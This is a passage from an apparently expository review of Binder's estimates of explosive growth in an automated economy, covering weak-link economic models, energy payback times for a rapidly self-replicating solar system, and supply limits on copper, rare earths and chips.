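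Combining such changes, Binder estimates a maximum growth rate of between 1 and 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The upper part of the range relies on comparing dollar values across seven decades, which is an unreliable way to compare a 1947 machine with a modern one. Binder also did not recalculate the effect of using up oil and ores. The estimate still shows that the one-year doubling time is not a hard limit, even with existing technology.

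### Jones and Tonetti's weak links

Many economists expect AI to speed up growth far less. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises the economist Charles Jones's observation that American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, even though a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s.

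Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, explain this with a model in which production consists of many tasks and every one is essential. The tasks that people still do are weak links that limit the whole. How severely they limit it depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how well more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If machines could perform tasks that account for a share s of costs in unlimited quantities, output would be multiplied by

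(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up 2% of the American economy, and Jones and Tonetti estimate that cognitive work makes up a third. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.3, the value they prefer, unlimited free software would raise output by less than 1%, and unlimited cognitive work would raise it by about 19%.

Jones and Tonetti's formula implies that automating 19 tasks out of 20 would raise output to only 3.6 times its original level, while Binder claims that production could grow twentyfold if people still had to do one task in 20. The results differ because Binder moves all the workers to the remaining task, and the formula leaves them where they are. If they also moved in Jones and Tonetti's model, and could do the new work equally well, output would rise a further twentyfold, to about 72 times its original level. Output could therefore grow enormously despite weak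 links if people can change jobs.

After that, however, growth would slow to the rate at which people improve at the remaining task, which Jones and Tonetti assume to be 0.5% a year. Growth speeds up permanently only if machines can do every task. Output then depends on capital alone, as in Binder's calculation, and Jones and Tonetti agree that it would grow explosively. Trammell and Korinek likewise find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth, but automating research alone might not.

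The main disagreement is therefore over whether and when full automation will happen. Binder assumes it. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from the past, in which machines did 33% of tasks in 1950, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. At the recent pace, the share left to people halves about every 40 years. If that pace continues, growth in their model reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improved as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth would approach 10% by 2040. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) gives a later figure of 13% for that case.

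The historical automation shares are weak evidence. Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT to list tasks and judge how far industry had automated each one, which they call a "heroic measurement". If automation actually happened at half the pace they estimated, their lower estimate of how much faster machines improve than workers would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

Coey (2026) objects in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that such a model includes little that is specific to AI. Firms would direct their research at the remaining bottlenecks, and investment could add digital workers much as it adds machines. Adding these features to the model would bring it closer to Binder's.

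Saving is another difference between the two. Jones and Tonetti assume that the economy always reinvests 20% of its output, has $2.50 of capital for each dollar of yearly output, and loses 5% of its capital to wear each year. Even if machines could suddenly do everything equally well, capital would at first grow by only 0.2/2.5 − 0.05, or 3% a year. Reinvesting everything would raise that to 35%. Full automation would give investors a strong reason to save more, so the fixed 20% rate probably makes growth in the model too slow in this case.

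Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) attributes nearly all of the disagreement to different estimates of when robots will do general physical work as well as a typical person. It puts that date around 2030, predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, and interprets Jones's slower case as implying a date in the 2040s or later. Binder does not rely on an early date. He says current systems are not close to AGI and that his attempts to automate his own job have failed.

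However, physical growth would not require machines to do every human job. Jones and Tonetti list some tasks that people may keep for decades: comforting a dementia patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a business deal and playing professional sport. Gross domestic product counts care and entertainment, so its growth could slow, as Jones and Tonetti say, if people kept all five. But Binder measures physical output, and rewiring is the only one of these tasks that new mines, factories and power stations would clearly need.

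## How fast an energy supply could reproduce itself

Energy production is the slowest part of Binder's automated economy to reproduce, so later in his series he asks how much faster it could grow if engineers designed it for rapid copying.

### How payback time limits growth

Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) to build from raw materials and delivers 10 MJ a day. Its energy payback time is ten days. A thousand of these panels deliver 10,000 MJ a day, which is enough to build 100 more, so the stock can grow by at most 10% a day. If T is the payback time and all the energy goes into new panels, the growth rate is

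g = 1 / T

The stock then doubles in 0.69 × T, or just under seven days. This is shorter than the payback time because new panels start producing energy before the old ones have generated as much as it took to make them. If only a share s of the energy goes into new panels, the growth rate falls to s / T.

The formula gives an upper limit because it treats labour, land and factories as free. No economy that depends on the panels could keep growing faster than this limit, however productive its other machines were.

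Binder applies the same idea to whole industries, using the input–output tables. He again assumes robot workers, emergency use of every plant, and no offices or other facilities for human staff. If such an economy ran entirely on electricity from today's large solar farms, power generation would take about 1.6 years to generate as much energy as its supply chain used, so it could not grow faster than 0.64 a year. Machine tools, the next slowest of the industries he lists, would take about a month to produce their own replacements. The economy as a whole could grow at no more than 0.48 a year, doubling in about 17 months.

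Fossil fuels would allow a rate of 1.15 a year before construction delays, but would emit vast amounts of carbon dioxide. Even if energy were free, the rate would rise only to about 1.5, because the industries that make steel and machine tools would then limit it.

### The minimum energy for making materials

Engineers could shorten the payback time by using less energy to make each kilogram of material, or by using fewer kilograms. Thermodynamics limits the first option. Iron ore, for example, is mostly iron bound to oxygen, and no process can separate the two with less energy than the reaction's change in Gibbs free energy. This minimum is about 6.6 MJ per kilogram for steel and about 29 MJ per kilogram for aluminium.

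Standard reference figures for embodied energy are much higher, at 13 MJ per kilogram for steel and 76 MJ for aluminium. But they include the fuel that power stations burn to generate electricity, some of which is lost as heat that a solar-powered smelter wouldn't waste. Smelting aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours per tonne, or 54 MJ per kilogram, which is less than twice the minimum. The best steelworks also use no more than about twice the minimum for steel, and decades of effort have barely improved either ratio.

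Other materials are further from their minimum energy use. Copper's minimum is negative, because oxidising the sulphur in its ore releases more energy than freeing the metal requires. Copper production still uses a lot of energy because a mine has to process roughly 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

Getting closer to the minimum usually takes more equipment, such as extra stages to recover heat, and making that equipment also takes energy. A fast-growing economy might therefore do better with a simple, somewhat wasteful smelter that it could build quickly.

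### A solar farm designed to be copied

Using less material offers much larger savings. Binder's panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would unroll across the ground and fasten with steel staples, much as farmers lay plastic sheeting over soil. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light so well that each layer needs to be only half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

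The film would turn about 25% of sunlight into electricity. At a sunny site that averages 200 watts of sunlight per square metre over day and night, each square metre would deliver about 40 watts after losses from dust, heat and wiring. Making a square metre takes 4.1 MJ, so the film would generate as much energy as it took to make in about 1.2 days.

A usable power supply also needs cables, batteries and transmission lines. The table gives the direct energy needed for each watt of steady power delivered 1,000 kilometres away.

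| Part | Energy to build (MJ per watt) | Payback time (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Panels | 0.15 | 1.8 |
| Cables, converters and transmission | 0.57 | 6.6 |
| Storage | 0.17 | 2.0 |
| **Total** | **0.90** | **10.4** |

The panels take longer here to generate the energy used to make them, because the system needs more of them to cover losses in storage. Binder chose iron–air batteries, which turn iron ore into metal as they charge and rust it as they discharge. They return only about 55% of the energy put in, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries. But lithium-ion batteries contain roughly ten times as much material for the same storage, whereas iron ore takes almost no energy to obtain.

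When power is sent 1,000 kilometres, adding batteries shortens the payback time from 12.3 days to 10.4. Without batteries, the line would carry no power at night and peak at noon. Because losses rise with the square of the current, the line would then need about 2.5 times as much metal as one carrying the same average power steadily.

Binder designs every part to last one year, whereas today's solar farms last about 25 years. The shorter life would make very little difference in such a fast-growing system. If the stock doubled every 16 days, it would double almost 23 times in a year, so fewer than one panel in a million would be a year old.

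If every material were made with the thermodynamic minimum of energy, the payback time would fall further, to 3.4 days. No real factory could achieve this, so the figure is mainly useful for showing how little improved chemistry could shorten the payback time.

### From ten days to sixteen

With a payback time of 10.4 days, the system could double in about a week if building its factories took no energy. The energy used to build a smelter hardly matters today, because it is spread over decades of production. But in an economy growing at rate g, the average age of equipment is only 1/g, so when growth is fast, each smelter has produced much less metal by the time the next one is needed.

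Binder's aluminium smelting cell shows how he accounts for this. The cell itself embodies about 2.6 million MJ, and the aluminium it makes in a year embodies about 62 million. The energy passing through the cell therefore equals the energy used to build it after about 16 days, which is its breakeven time, b. If a production step adds t days to the payback time directly, then including its equipment raises this to t × (1 + gb). Adding up all the steps gives

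T = T₀ + gS

where T₀ is the direct payback time and S is the sum of t × b over all the steps. For the system with storage and a 1,000-kilometre line, T₀ is 10.4 days and S is 154 square days. Since growth cannot exceed 1/T, the fastest rate satisfies

Sg² + T₀g = 1

The solution is a growth rate of 0.054 a day, or about 20 a year. At that rate, the factories add just over 8 days to the payback time, bringing it to about 19 days, and the system doubles in 13 days.

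Delays account for the rest of the doubling time. Refining copper takes about a week, though the system uses little of it, and a solar field finished at sunset delivers nothing until morning. Most of the factories would take two to three weeks to build, and the hottest would take up to five because furnace linings crack unless they are warmed slowly. Energy spent a time τ before it yields any power counts e^(gτ) times as much, since the system could have used it to grow in the meantime. At a growth rate g of 16 a year, energy spent three weeks early counts 2.5 times. With these delays, the doubling time is about 16 days.

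| Design | Direct payback time | Doubling time with factories | Doubling time with factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| On site, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| On site, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

These figures are for factories that stand next to one another. When Binder added up to twelve days of transport and waiting at every link in the supply chain, the doubling times still ranged from about ten days to a month.

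### The untested parts

Nobody has built this system, and several parts of it exist only in laboratories or on paper. Two-layer perovskite cells have reached 28% efficiency in the laboratory, but manufacturers do not yet make them at scale, and Binder's cells would have to survive a year outdoors behind very thin protective layers. If they failed sooner, growth might slow only modestly, because the film accounts for only 1.8 of the 10.4 days. Replacing all of it every month would take about 6% of the system's output, plus the robots' time.

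The batteries rely on a catalyst that researchers have run for only hundreds of hours, far less than the 8,760 hours in a year. Binder expects simpler catalysts to lower the batteries' efficiency from 55% to about 50%, a tolerable loss.

The assumption that robot labour is abundant matters more. Robots would have to lay the film, string the lines and build the factories around the clock, about as quickly as human crews do. If there were too few robots, the solar fields could spread only as fast as the number of robots grew, and robots have a much longer supply chain than plastic film.

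The factory designs are another weak point. According to Forethought, Binder has a doctorate in physics and works on biosecurity. He used the AI models Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 to help design the power system and size the equipment for its 36 production processes. Claude also estimated how long each factory would take to build. An experienced plant engineer might find missing equipment in any of these designs.

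Binder checks the results against the American economy. For most of his factories, the equipment needed ranges from one-sixth of what real industries use to about the same amount, but his delivery fleet needs only about one-nineteenth. If every part of the system needed as much equipment as it does today, the doubling time would rise from 13 days to 32, not counting construction delays. This comparison is a better test than checking each design by eye, and it suggests that errors in the designs are more likely to lengthen the doubling time from weeks to months than to decades.

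But the calculation covers only energy and the factories that supply it. Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and computer chips, whose production is harder to calculate from physical principles. Even if power supplies could double in 16 days, an economy short of chips could take a year to double.

Growth this fast would also soon run out of land. Panels producing 40 watts per square metre would have to cover about 450,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Sweden, to supply 18 terawatts, close to the world's present energy use. If that area then doubled every 16 days, the panels would cover all the land on Earth in less than five months.

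### What fast-growing organisms leave out

The fastest microalgae and cyanobacteria (photosynthetic bacteria) double every couple of hours in good conditions. They use sunlight to build copies of themselves, so physics allows a solar-powered system to double in far less than 16 days.

Algae avoid most of the work that slows Binder's system. In the solar design, transmission and the other electrical equipment take nearly four times as much energy to build as the panels. An algal cell takes its materials from the surrounding water and uses energy where it captures it. But it cannot generate electricity for other machines, send energy over long distances, or form a large, stable structure such as a bridge or a furnace.

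Nanotechnology might combine some of the advantages of both. If its machines worked entirely with local energy and materials, Binder cannot rule out energy production doubling in several days. But if the machines had to store power overnight and send it across a country, their batteries and wires would face the same physical limits as larger ones, and doubling would again take weeks.

### The electricity supply now

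The world's electricity supply is growing far more slowly than these rates. The International Energy Agency's (IEA's) November 2026 outlook projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year by 2030 if governments carry out their stated policies (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). They used 485 TWh in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, which had projected 950 TWh for 2030. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports the same outlook's emissions forecast, which implies that fossil fuels will still supply much of the extra power.

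The table compares these rates with Binder's results. The world electricity figure comes from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*, and the renewables figure comes from its *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*.

| What is growing | Basis | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| World electricity demand | 3.6% growth forecast for 2026 | 20 years |
| Renewable generation | 8% a year forecast to 2030 | 9 years |
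| Data centres' electricity use | 485 TWh in 2025, 1,000 TWh in 2030 | just under 5 years |
| Capacity of specialised AI data centres | more than tripled in 18 months | under 1 year |
| Solar design, using today's amounts of factory equipment | calculated, no construction delays | 32 days |
| Solar design, with new factories and delays | calculated | 16 days |

The fourth row shows that people can already double a stock of complex equipment in less than a year when they want it enough. But specialised AI data centres are a small part of the economy and can draw on the rest of it for steel, chips and electricians. An energy system the size of the world's could not rely on existing industries in this way, because they would need to grow too.

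Even this small sector is running into shortages. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports that orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. The electricity grid is another obstacle. *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, reports the IEA's finding that fewer than 100 large AI projects would together need 50 gigawatts, about Britain's peak demand.

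Projects totalling more than 2,500 gigawatts, including solar farms, batteries and data centres, are waiting for a grid connection worldwide, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. The agency estimates that grids could take up to 1,600 gigawatts of these projects in the near term with better use of existing lines and more flexible rules. If so, much of the queue is due to rules and how operators run their grids, and a shorter energy payback time would not reduce it.

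### Why both sets of figures can be right

Energy payback time does not limit the growth of solar power today. The IEA expects solar output to rise by more than 600 TWh a year until 2030. Today's panels take about a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, so building that much new capacity takes roughly 600 TWh a year, or about 2% of the world's electricity use. Panels with a payback time of ten days would save most of that energy, but developers would still need buyers, land and grid connections. Payback time would become the main limit only if an economy put most of its energy into building more energy supply.

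The forecasts also assume different uses of AI. The IEA estimated how AI might affect economic growth through productivity gains in individual tasks, mostly in knowledge-intensive services, and found that these gains could raise world energy demand in 2035 by 1–4% above the existing trend. Binder instead assumes that robots build the mines, factories and solar fields, and that their owners reinvest everything. His calculation therefore does not contradict the IEA's forecast, which is weak evidence about what would happen under his assumptions.

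Delays like today's would still slow growth in Binder's economy. If every new solar field had to wait a year after completion before it could deliver power, his formula would give a doubling time of more than three months instead of 16 days. An automated economy could avoid some of that wait by putting factories beside the solar fields, which would also remove the need for long transmission lines.

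Some American data-centre developers are already trying to avoid the grid by generating power on site from natural gas. About a fifth of these projects have started clearing land or building. But a reliable supply requires 30–70% more generating equipment than would be needed just to meet demand, and the developers have to compete with other buyers for scarce turbines.

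## Metals, magnets and chips: what the supply records show

Gas turbines are scarce because too few factories make them, and more factories would end the shortage. A metal shortage could last longer if the Earth held too little ore worth mining. But most claims that a metal is about to run out are based on confusing its reserves, resources and yearly output.

### Reserves, resources and yearly output

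Reserves are the ore that miners have located and could extract at a profit with current prices and methods. Resources also include deposits that are too poor to mine profitably or that geologists know less well, and some estimates add undiscovered deposits. Yearly output is the amount that mines produce in a year.

Copper reserves contain about 980 million tonnes of metal, enough for about 43 years at the current mining rate of about 23 million tonnes a year. Copper could last longer than that, because companies have little reason to explore for ore they would not dig for decades, and a higher price or a better method turns resources into reserves. In *Rare earth elements*, the IEA likewise advises readers to treat rare-earth reserves "not as a fixed map of scarcity, but as a snapshot".

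Identified copper resources total about 2.1 billion tonnes, and estimates that include undiscovered deposits reach 5 or 6 billion. Reserves are part of resources, so adding them together counts the same ore twice. MacAskill and Moorhouse make this mistake in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* when they put the world's copper at 6.58 billion tonnes. The correct total from their figures is about 5.6 billion.

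Dividing reserves by today's output can also overestimate how long they will last. If copper output doubled every 14 months, as Binder calculates it could in an automated economy, today's reserves would last five and a half years, and all the estimated resources would last only a little over eight.

### Copper and poorer ores

In 1900 miners typically dug rock containing about 2% copper. The average grade is now about 0.5%, so each tonne of metal takes 200 tonnes of rock instead of 50. If the grade halves again, mines will have to crush and grind twice as much rock for each tonne of copper, using roughly twice the energy.

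A copper smelter's energy use does not depend on the ore's original grade, because mills first concentrate the ore to about 30% copper. Fizaine and Court compared 34 metals and found that halving the grade raises energy use by only about half when smelting is included. The energy used in mining alone can more than double when the grade halves, because poorer ore often needs finer grinding. In Chile, average grades fell by a quarter between 2003 and 2013 while the copper mines' energy use rose by 46%, though part of that rise came from producing more copper.

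Energy use may rise far more sharply at very low grades. In 1976 the geologist Brian Skinner proposed that scarce metals such as copper, nickel and zinc occur in the crust in two forms. In ore, copper forms its own mineral grains, which a mill can separate from the rock. In ordinary rock, single copper atoms sit inside silicate crystals, and a refiner would have to break down the whole rock chemically to release them. The boundary between the two, called the "mineralogical barrier", probably lies near 0.1% copper. Extracting copper from rock below that grade would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Iron and aluminium have no such barrier because they are so common.

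The barrier weakens one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's arguments. They calculate that enough solar power for a hundredfold rise in energy use would take 20 billion tonnes of copper, far more than all estimated resources. They argue that the continental crust holds 132 trillion tonnes and that 15% of this would be enough. By their figures, 0.015% would be enough, but nearly all the copper in the crust lies below the barrier.

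Their other suggestion, using less copper, is more promising. Binder's thin-film solar design needs about 0.9 tonnes of copper per megawatt, rather than the 5.5 tonnes they assume. The same amount of power would then take about 3 billion tonnes, which is within the estimated resources.

Binder also estimated how much more equipment mines would need per tonne of metal if the economy were larger. He assumes that nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use, so doubling the economy would require mining about that much again.

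| Size of economy | Copper mined since mining began | Grade of the last ore mined | Mining capital per tonne of copper | Mining capital per tonne of nickel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | 0.8 billion tonnes | 0.5% | 1 | 1 |
| 2 times | 1.6 billion tonnes | 0.37% | 1.4 times | 1.5 times |
| 5 times | 4 billion tonnes | 0.25% | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| 10 times | 8 billion tonnes | 0.15% | 3.3 times | under 4 times, with seabed ore |

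Tenfold economic growth would require another 7.2 billion tonnes of copper, more than even the estimates that include undiscovered deposits. The copper figures at that scale are doubtful, and Binder says his extrapolation probably breaks down there. Up to fivefold growth, the extra cost of copper looks bearable because mining is such a small part of the economy. Iron is less of a constraint, since even tenfold growth would raise the capital needed per tonne by at most a factor of 1.4.

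The economy could also replace much of its copper with aluminium, which makes up about 8% of the crust. Aluminium conducts 61% as well as copper in a wire of the same thickness but is a third as dense. An aluminium cable for the same current therefore has about 1.6 times the cross-section and half the weight. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers wound with it are about 1.3 times larger and heavier, which hardly matters in a substation but would be a problem in a robot's wrist. If copper became expensive, power companies could switch first and leave the copper for compact machines.

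Mining investment depends heavily on prices. According to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026), companies focused on copper invested 8% more in 2025, while lithium specialists cut investment by around 40% after oversupply pushed prices down. Lithium reserves would last about 125 years at present output, so low investment is a poor measure of how much lithium is in the ground.

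### Elements for solar panels

A few elements in Binder's solar power system would run short much sooner than copper. The table divides each element's known reserves by the amount the system needs per terawatt.

| Element | Needed per terawatt | Reserves | Power at which reserves run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 3,100 tonnes | at most 190,000 tonnes | 60 TW |
| Iodine | 91,000 tonnes | 6.3 million tonnes | 70 TW |
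| Tin | 12,400 tonnes | 6 million tonnes | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 259,000 tonnes | 140 million tonnes | 540 TW |
| Copper | 884,000 tonnes | 980 million tonnes | 1,100 TW |

Caesium would run out at about three times the world's present energy use, which is fewer than two doublings. Only the light-absorbing layer needs it, and Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible, though he has not worked one out. Iodine is less of a worry because seawater contains a vast amount, though extracting it would cost more.

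These amounts are enough to build the system once. Binder's panels last only a year, so every year their owners would have to recover the caesium and iodine from old film or mine the same amount again.

### Why robots use rare-earth magnets

An electric motor turns because a magnetic field pushes on wires that carry current. Its turning force, or torque, depends on the strength of the field, the current and the size of the motor. A permanent magnet provides a field without using current, and a stronger magnet gives the same torque with a smaller motor or less current. Less current means less heat. A robot holding a heavy box at arm's length needs high torque even when it is still, and *Humanoid Locomotion and Manipulation* (2025) notes that the high current required can overheat the motor and strain its electronics.

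The magnets in most robot joints are made of neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium and praseodymium together make up more than a quarter of the magnet's mass. Because heat weakens these magnets, manufacturers usually add a few per cent of dysprosium or terbium. Neodymium, praseodymium, dysprosium and terbium are all rare earths, a group of 17 metals that are fairly plentiful in the Earth's crust but rarely concentrated. Rare earths are so chemically similar that separating them takes many steps.

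A humanoid robot typically has more than 40 motors containing 2–4 kilograms of magnet in total, according to Argus Media's *China's NdFeB output capacity to grow on strong demand*. Alden, in *The robot boom has a magnet problem*, gives a range of 2–4.5 kilograms from published estimates. Alden, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, calculates that an average robot's magnets contain 0.92 kilograms of neodymium and praseodymium. A million robots a year would need

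1,000,000 × 0.92 kg = 920 tonnes

of these two metals. The world sold about 87,000 tonnes of them in 2024, so the robots' share would be 920 / 87,000, or about 1.1%. The full range of magnet masses gives 0.7–1.5%.

This share would be slightly higher if measured against magnet production alone, because some of the metal goes to other uses. Adamas Intelligence's *Humanoid robots and the future of motors and NdFeB markets* estimates that 10 billion humanoids would take 186 years of magnet production, or 1.9% of a year's output per million robots. On either estimate, making a million humanoids a year would put little strain on world supply.

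The dysprosium requirement is less certain because robot makers do not disclose how heat-resistant their magnets are. Alden's figures imply about 57 tonnes for a million robots, or 1.2% of the combined supply of dysprosium and terbium after allowing for terbium's greater effect. Using magnets of the next heat-resistance grade up could raise the requirement by half.

If each robot contained 0.92 kilograms of neodymium and praseodymium, making about 95 million robots a year would use as much of the two metals as was sold in 2024. An industry making a million robots a year would reach that level in between six and seven doublings. Magnet production would have to grow too, and electric cars provide some evidence that it could. Their sales grew by about 50% a year from 2014 to 2024, when they exceeded 17 million. Demand for the four magnet metals doubled over roughly the same period, but cars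 still accounted for only 9% of it at the end, so suppliers never had to grow nearly as fast as car sales. If robots became the main buyers of magnets, suppliers would have to grow nearly as fast as robot production.

### China's export licences

The supply is also concentrated in one country. The IEA reports that in 2024 China did 60% of the world's mining of magnet rare earths and 91% of the refining, and made 94% of the high-performance magnets. In 2005, it made about half of the world's high-performance magnets.

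In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, and for magnets containing them. Exports fell sharply in April and May. Many carmakers in the United States and Europe struggled to find magnets, and some cut production or temporarily closed factories. Exports recovered over the following months as China granted licences, but magnets made elsewhere continued to sell at a premium.

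China announced much wider controls in October 2025. They would have covered foreign products that contained Chinese rare earths or relied on Chinese processing technology. China suspended the controls for a year in November.

Replacing Chinese supply would take a long time. Refiners elsewhere produce about 7,800 tonnes of neodymium and praseodymium a year, enough for some 8.5 million robots if robot makers bought all of it. The IEA estimates that existing and planned capacity outside China would meet about half of non-Chinese demand for mined magnet rare earths in 2035, but only a quarter of demand for refining and less than a fifth of demand for magnets. Few companies outside China make the necessary equipment, and delivery can take several years. The IEA puts the investment needed over the next decade at about $60 billion. This is small for an industry on which so many others depend, so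 the main obstacles seem to be equipment, skills and doubts about future prices.

### Gearboxes, screws and motors without rare earths

Robot designers can use less magnet material by adding gears. A gearbox with a ratio of 100:1 turns one newton-metre of motor torque into nearly 100 at the joint, but the joint moves a hundred times more slowly than the motor. A joint that needs 100 newton-metres could use a small motor with a 100:1 gearbox or a motor about twelve times as strong with an 8:1 gearbox.

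Western humanoids tend to have high-ratio gearboxes, whose parts must fit precisely. Chinese companies can buy magnets cheaply, so they tend to choose larger motors with ratios below 10:1, which also move more dynamically. Alden says this choice accounts for much of the range from 2 to 4.5 kilograms of magnet, and argues that precision gearboxes are not a bottleneck for Western manufacturers. *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite* (2025) presents a small humanoid with 3D-printed plastic gearboxes and parts from ordinary online shops. Its gears suit a research robot better than one that has to lift heavy loads for years, but they show that a useful gearbox does not always require a specialist supplier.

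Some humanoids also use roller screws, which turn a motor's rotation into a straight push. Threaded rollers between the screw and its nut spread the load, so a thin screw can carry a large force. As with bearings, the steel is ordinary but hard to machine precisely, so a shortage of roller screws would come from a lack of grinding machines and skill.

Motors can also do without rare earths. Ferrite magnets, made mainly of iron oxide, store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare-earth magnets. But a ferrite motor is only about 30% heavier for the same torque, because magnets are a small part of a motor's mass and designers can shape the surrounding iron to concentrate the field. The extra weight would be acceptable in most robot joints but awkward in the fingers. Other motors create their field with current and need no magnets. They suit cars better than robots, because a robot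 would use power and heat up whenever it held a pose.

A new magnet material without rare earths could remove the problem. *Data-driven high-throughput search for the accelerated discovery of rare-earth-free permanent magnets* (2025) describes a computer search that started from 8,372 two-element compounds without rare earths. AI could speed up such searches, but researchers would still have to make the best candidates and test whether they stay magnetic when hot.

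### Why advanced chip production grows slowly

Chips contain very little material, so their supply depends mainly on equipment. An advanced chip factory takes years to build, and each wafer (the silicon disc that chips are printed on) spends months going through hundreds of steps. The most advanced printing machines use extreme ultraviolet light and come from one Dutch company, ASML, which relies on a few specialised suppliers.

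SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* conservatively estimates that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, could process 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. At that pace, capacity would double in about 2.4 years, twice as long as Binder's automated economy takes to double under emergency use.

Computing power is growing much faster. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total capacity of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Part of this growth comes from better designs, and part comes from chipmakers shifting production from other products to AI chips. An automated economy could not rely on that shift for long, because it would need more chips of every kind.

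People who expect an industrial explosion disagree about how much chips would slow it. One reader of Binder's first post thought doubling advanced chip production every year with current technology could be difficult, and that even if chips kept up at first, they might become the main bottleneck after about the fourth doubling. The reader still expected fast growth overall. Binder replied that chips are only a small share of the capital the economy needs, and that spending more on the industry could compensate for its long delays. He also admitted that he had not studied chips in detail and that his tables might hide the problem inside larger industries.

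By Binder's own method, at a growth rate of 0.6 a year, equipment that takes three years to come into use counts e^(0.6 × 3), or about six, times as much as equipment available immediately. If chip factories made up 2% of the economy's capital, they would slow growth as if they made up 12%, which would be noticeable but not crippling. The calculation assumes that money can always buy more chip-making machines. If ASML's suppliers could expand by only 30% a year, extra spending would mostly raise prices.

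If newer chips ran short, an automated economy could use older kinds, which are good enough for motor controllers and many sensors. Using them for AI as well would take more chips and more electricity for the same work. A chip shortage is therefore more likely to slow the economy's first few doublings than to prevent growth.

### Huawei's data centre and Colossus 2

China offers some evidence of what happens when a country has plenty of energy but cannot buy the best chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images and public documents to study a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. The site is one of China's largest AI data centres but has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Cottier and Bye blame American export controls for Huawei's weaker chips and expect the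 site to remain far behind until at least 2028.

*Huawei Horinger*, by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that the Horinger site has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and that its computers use 170 megawatts. Epoch AI expects the site's power use to double by early 2028 but its computing capacity to rise by only about three-quarters. More electricity would do little to close the gap with Colossus 2 while good chips remained scarce.

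SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC could make more than enough of Huawei's processors if it gave them enough of its capacity. High-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor, is scarcer. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Over the same period, its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. The main constraint would thus begin to shift from memory to the performance of each chip.

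Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home.

### Geological, industrial and political shortages

Geology would limit caesium first, at about three times today's energy use, and then copper, in an economy five to ten times today's size. Substitutes could postpone both limits. Dysprosium is a harder case because it occurs mixed with other rare earths. Getting enough for five or ten times today's magnet production could mean mining a mass of rare earths 50 to 100 times that of the dysprosium itself. Few buyers would want most of the rest, though an automated economy could stockpile it.

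The shortages of chips, memory and precision parts come from limited manufacturing capacity, as does the shortage of magnets made outside China. Money and time can end these shortages, but the delay matters a great deal for an economy that might otherwise double in a year.

China's licences and America's chip controls are political and can end or return in a day, so they are harder to plan for than falling ore grades. China also restricted rare-earth exports in 2010, and prices rose as much as tenfold. It removed those controls after losing a case at the World Trade Organization. Their effect lasted longer in Japan, where manufacturers learned to use less and cut the country's demand for rare earths by 30%.

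A lack of permission also limits deep-sea mining. One region of the Pacific seabed holds an estimated 270 million tonnes of nickel, about twice the reserves on land, in lumps that machines could collect. As of 2025 nobody had mined it commercially, mainly because the International Seabed Authority had not finished its mining rules.

For now, neither China nor the United States could run a fully self-reproducing modern industry alone. China makes nearly all the magnets, and American companies depend on it for most of theirs, but it lacks the best chips, which those companies can buy. The first country to secure its own supply of what it lacks could keep doubling its industry without the other's consent.

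## Experiments with robots in places they were not trained for

A country with all the magnets and chips it needed could build robots quickly, but they would add little to its industry unless they could work in mines, factories and building sites where they had not been trained. Binder's growth rates are based on the assumption that they can. Researchers have begun to measure this ability, mostly in kitchens and bedrooms, which are mild environments but vary widely.

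### How a robot foundation model learns

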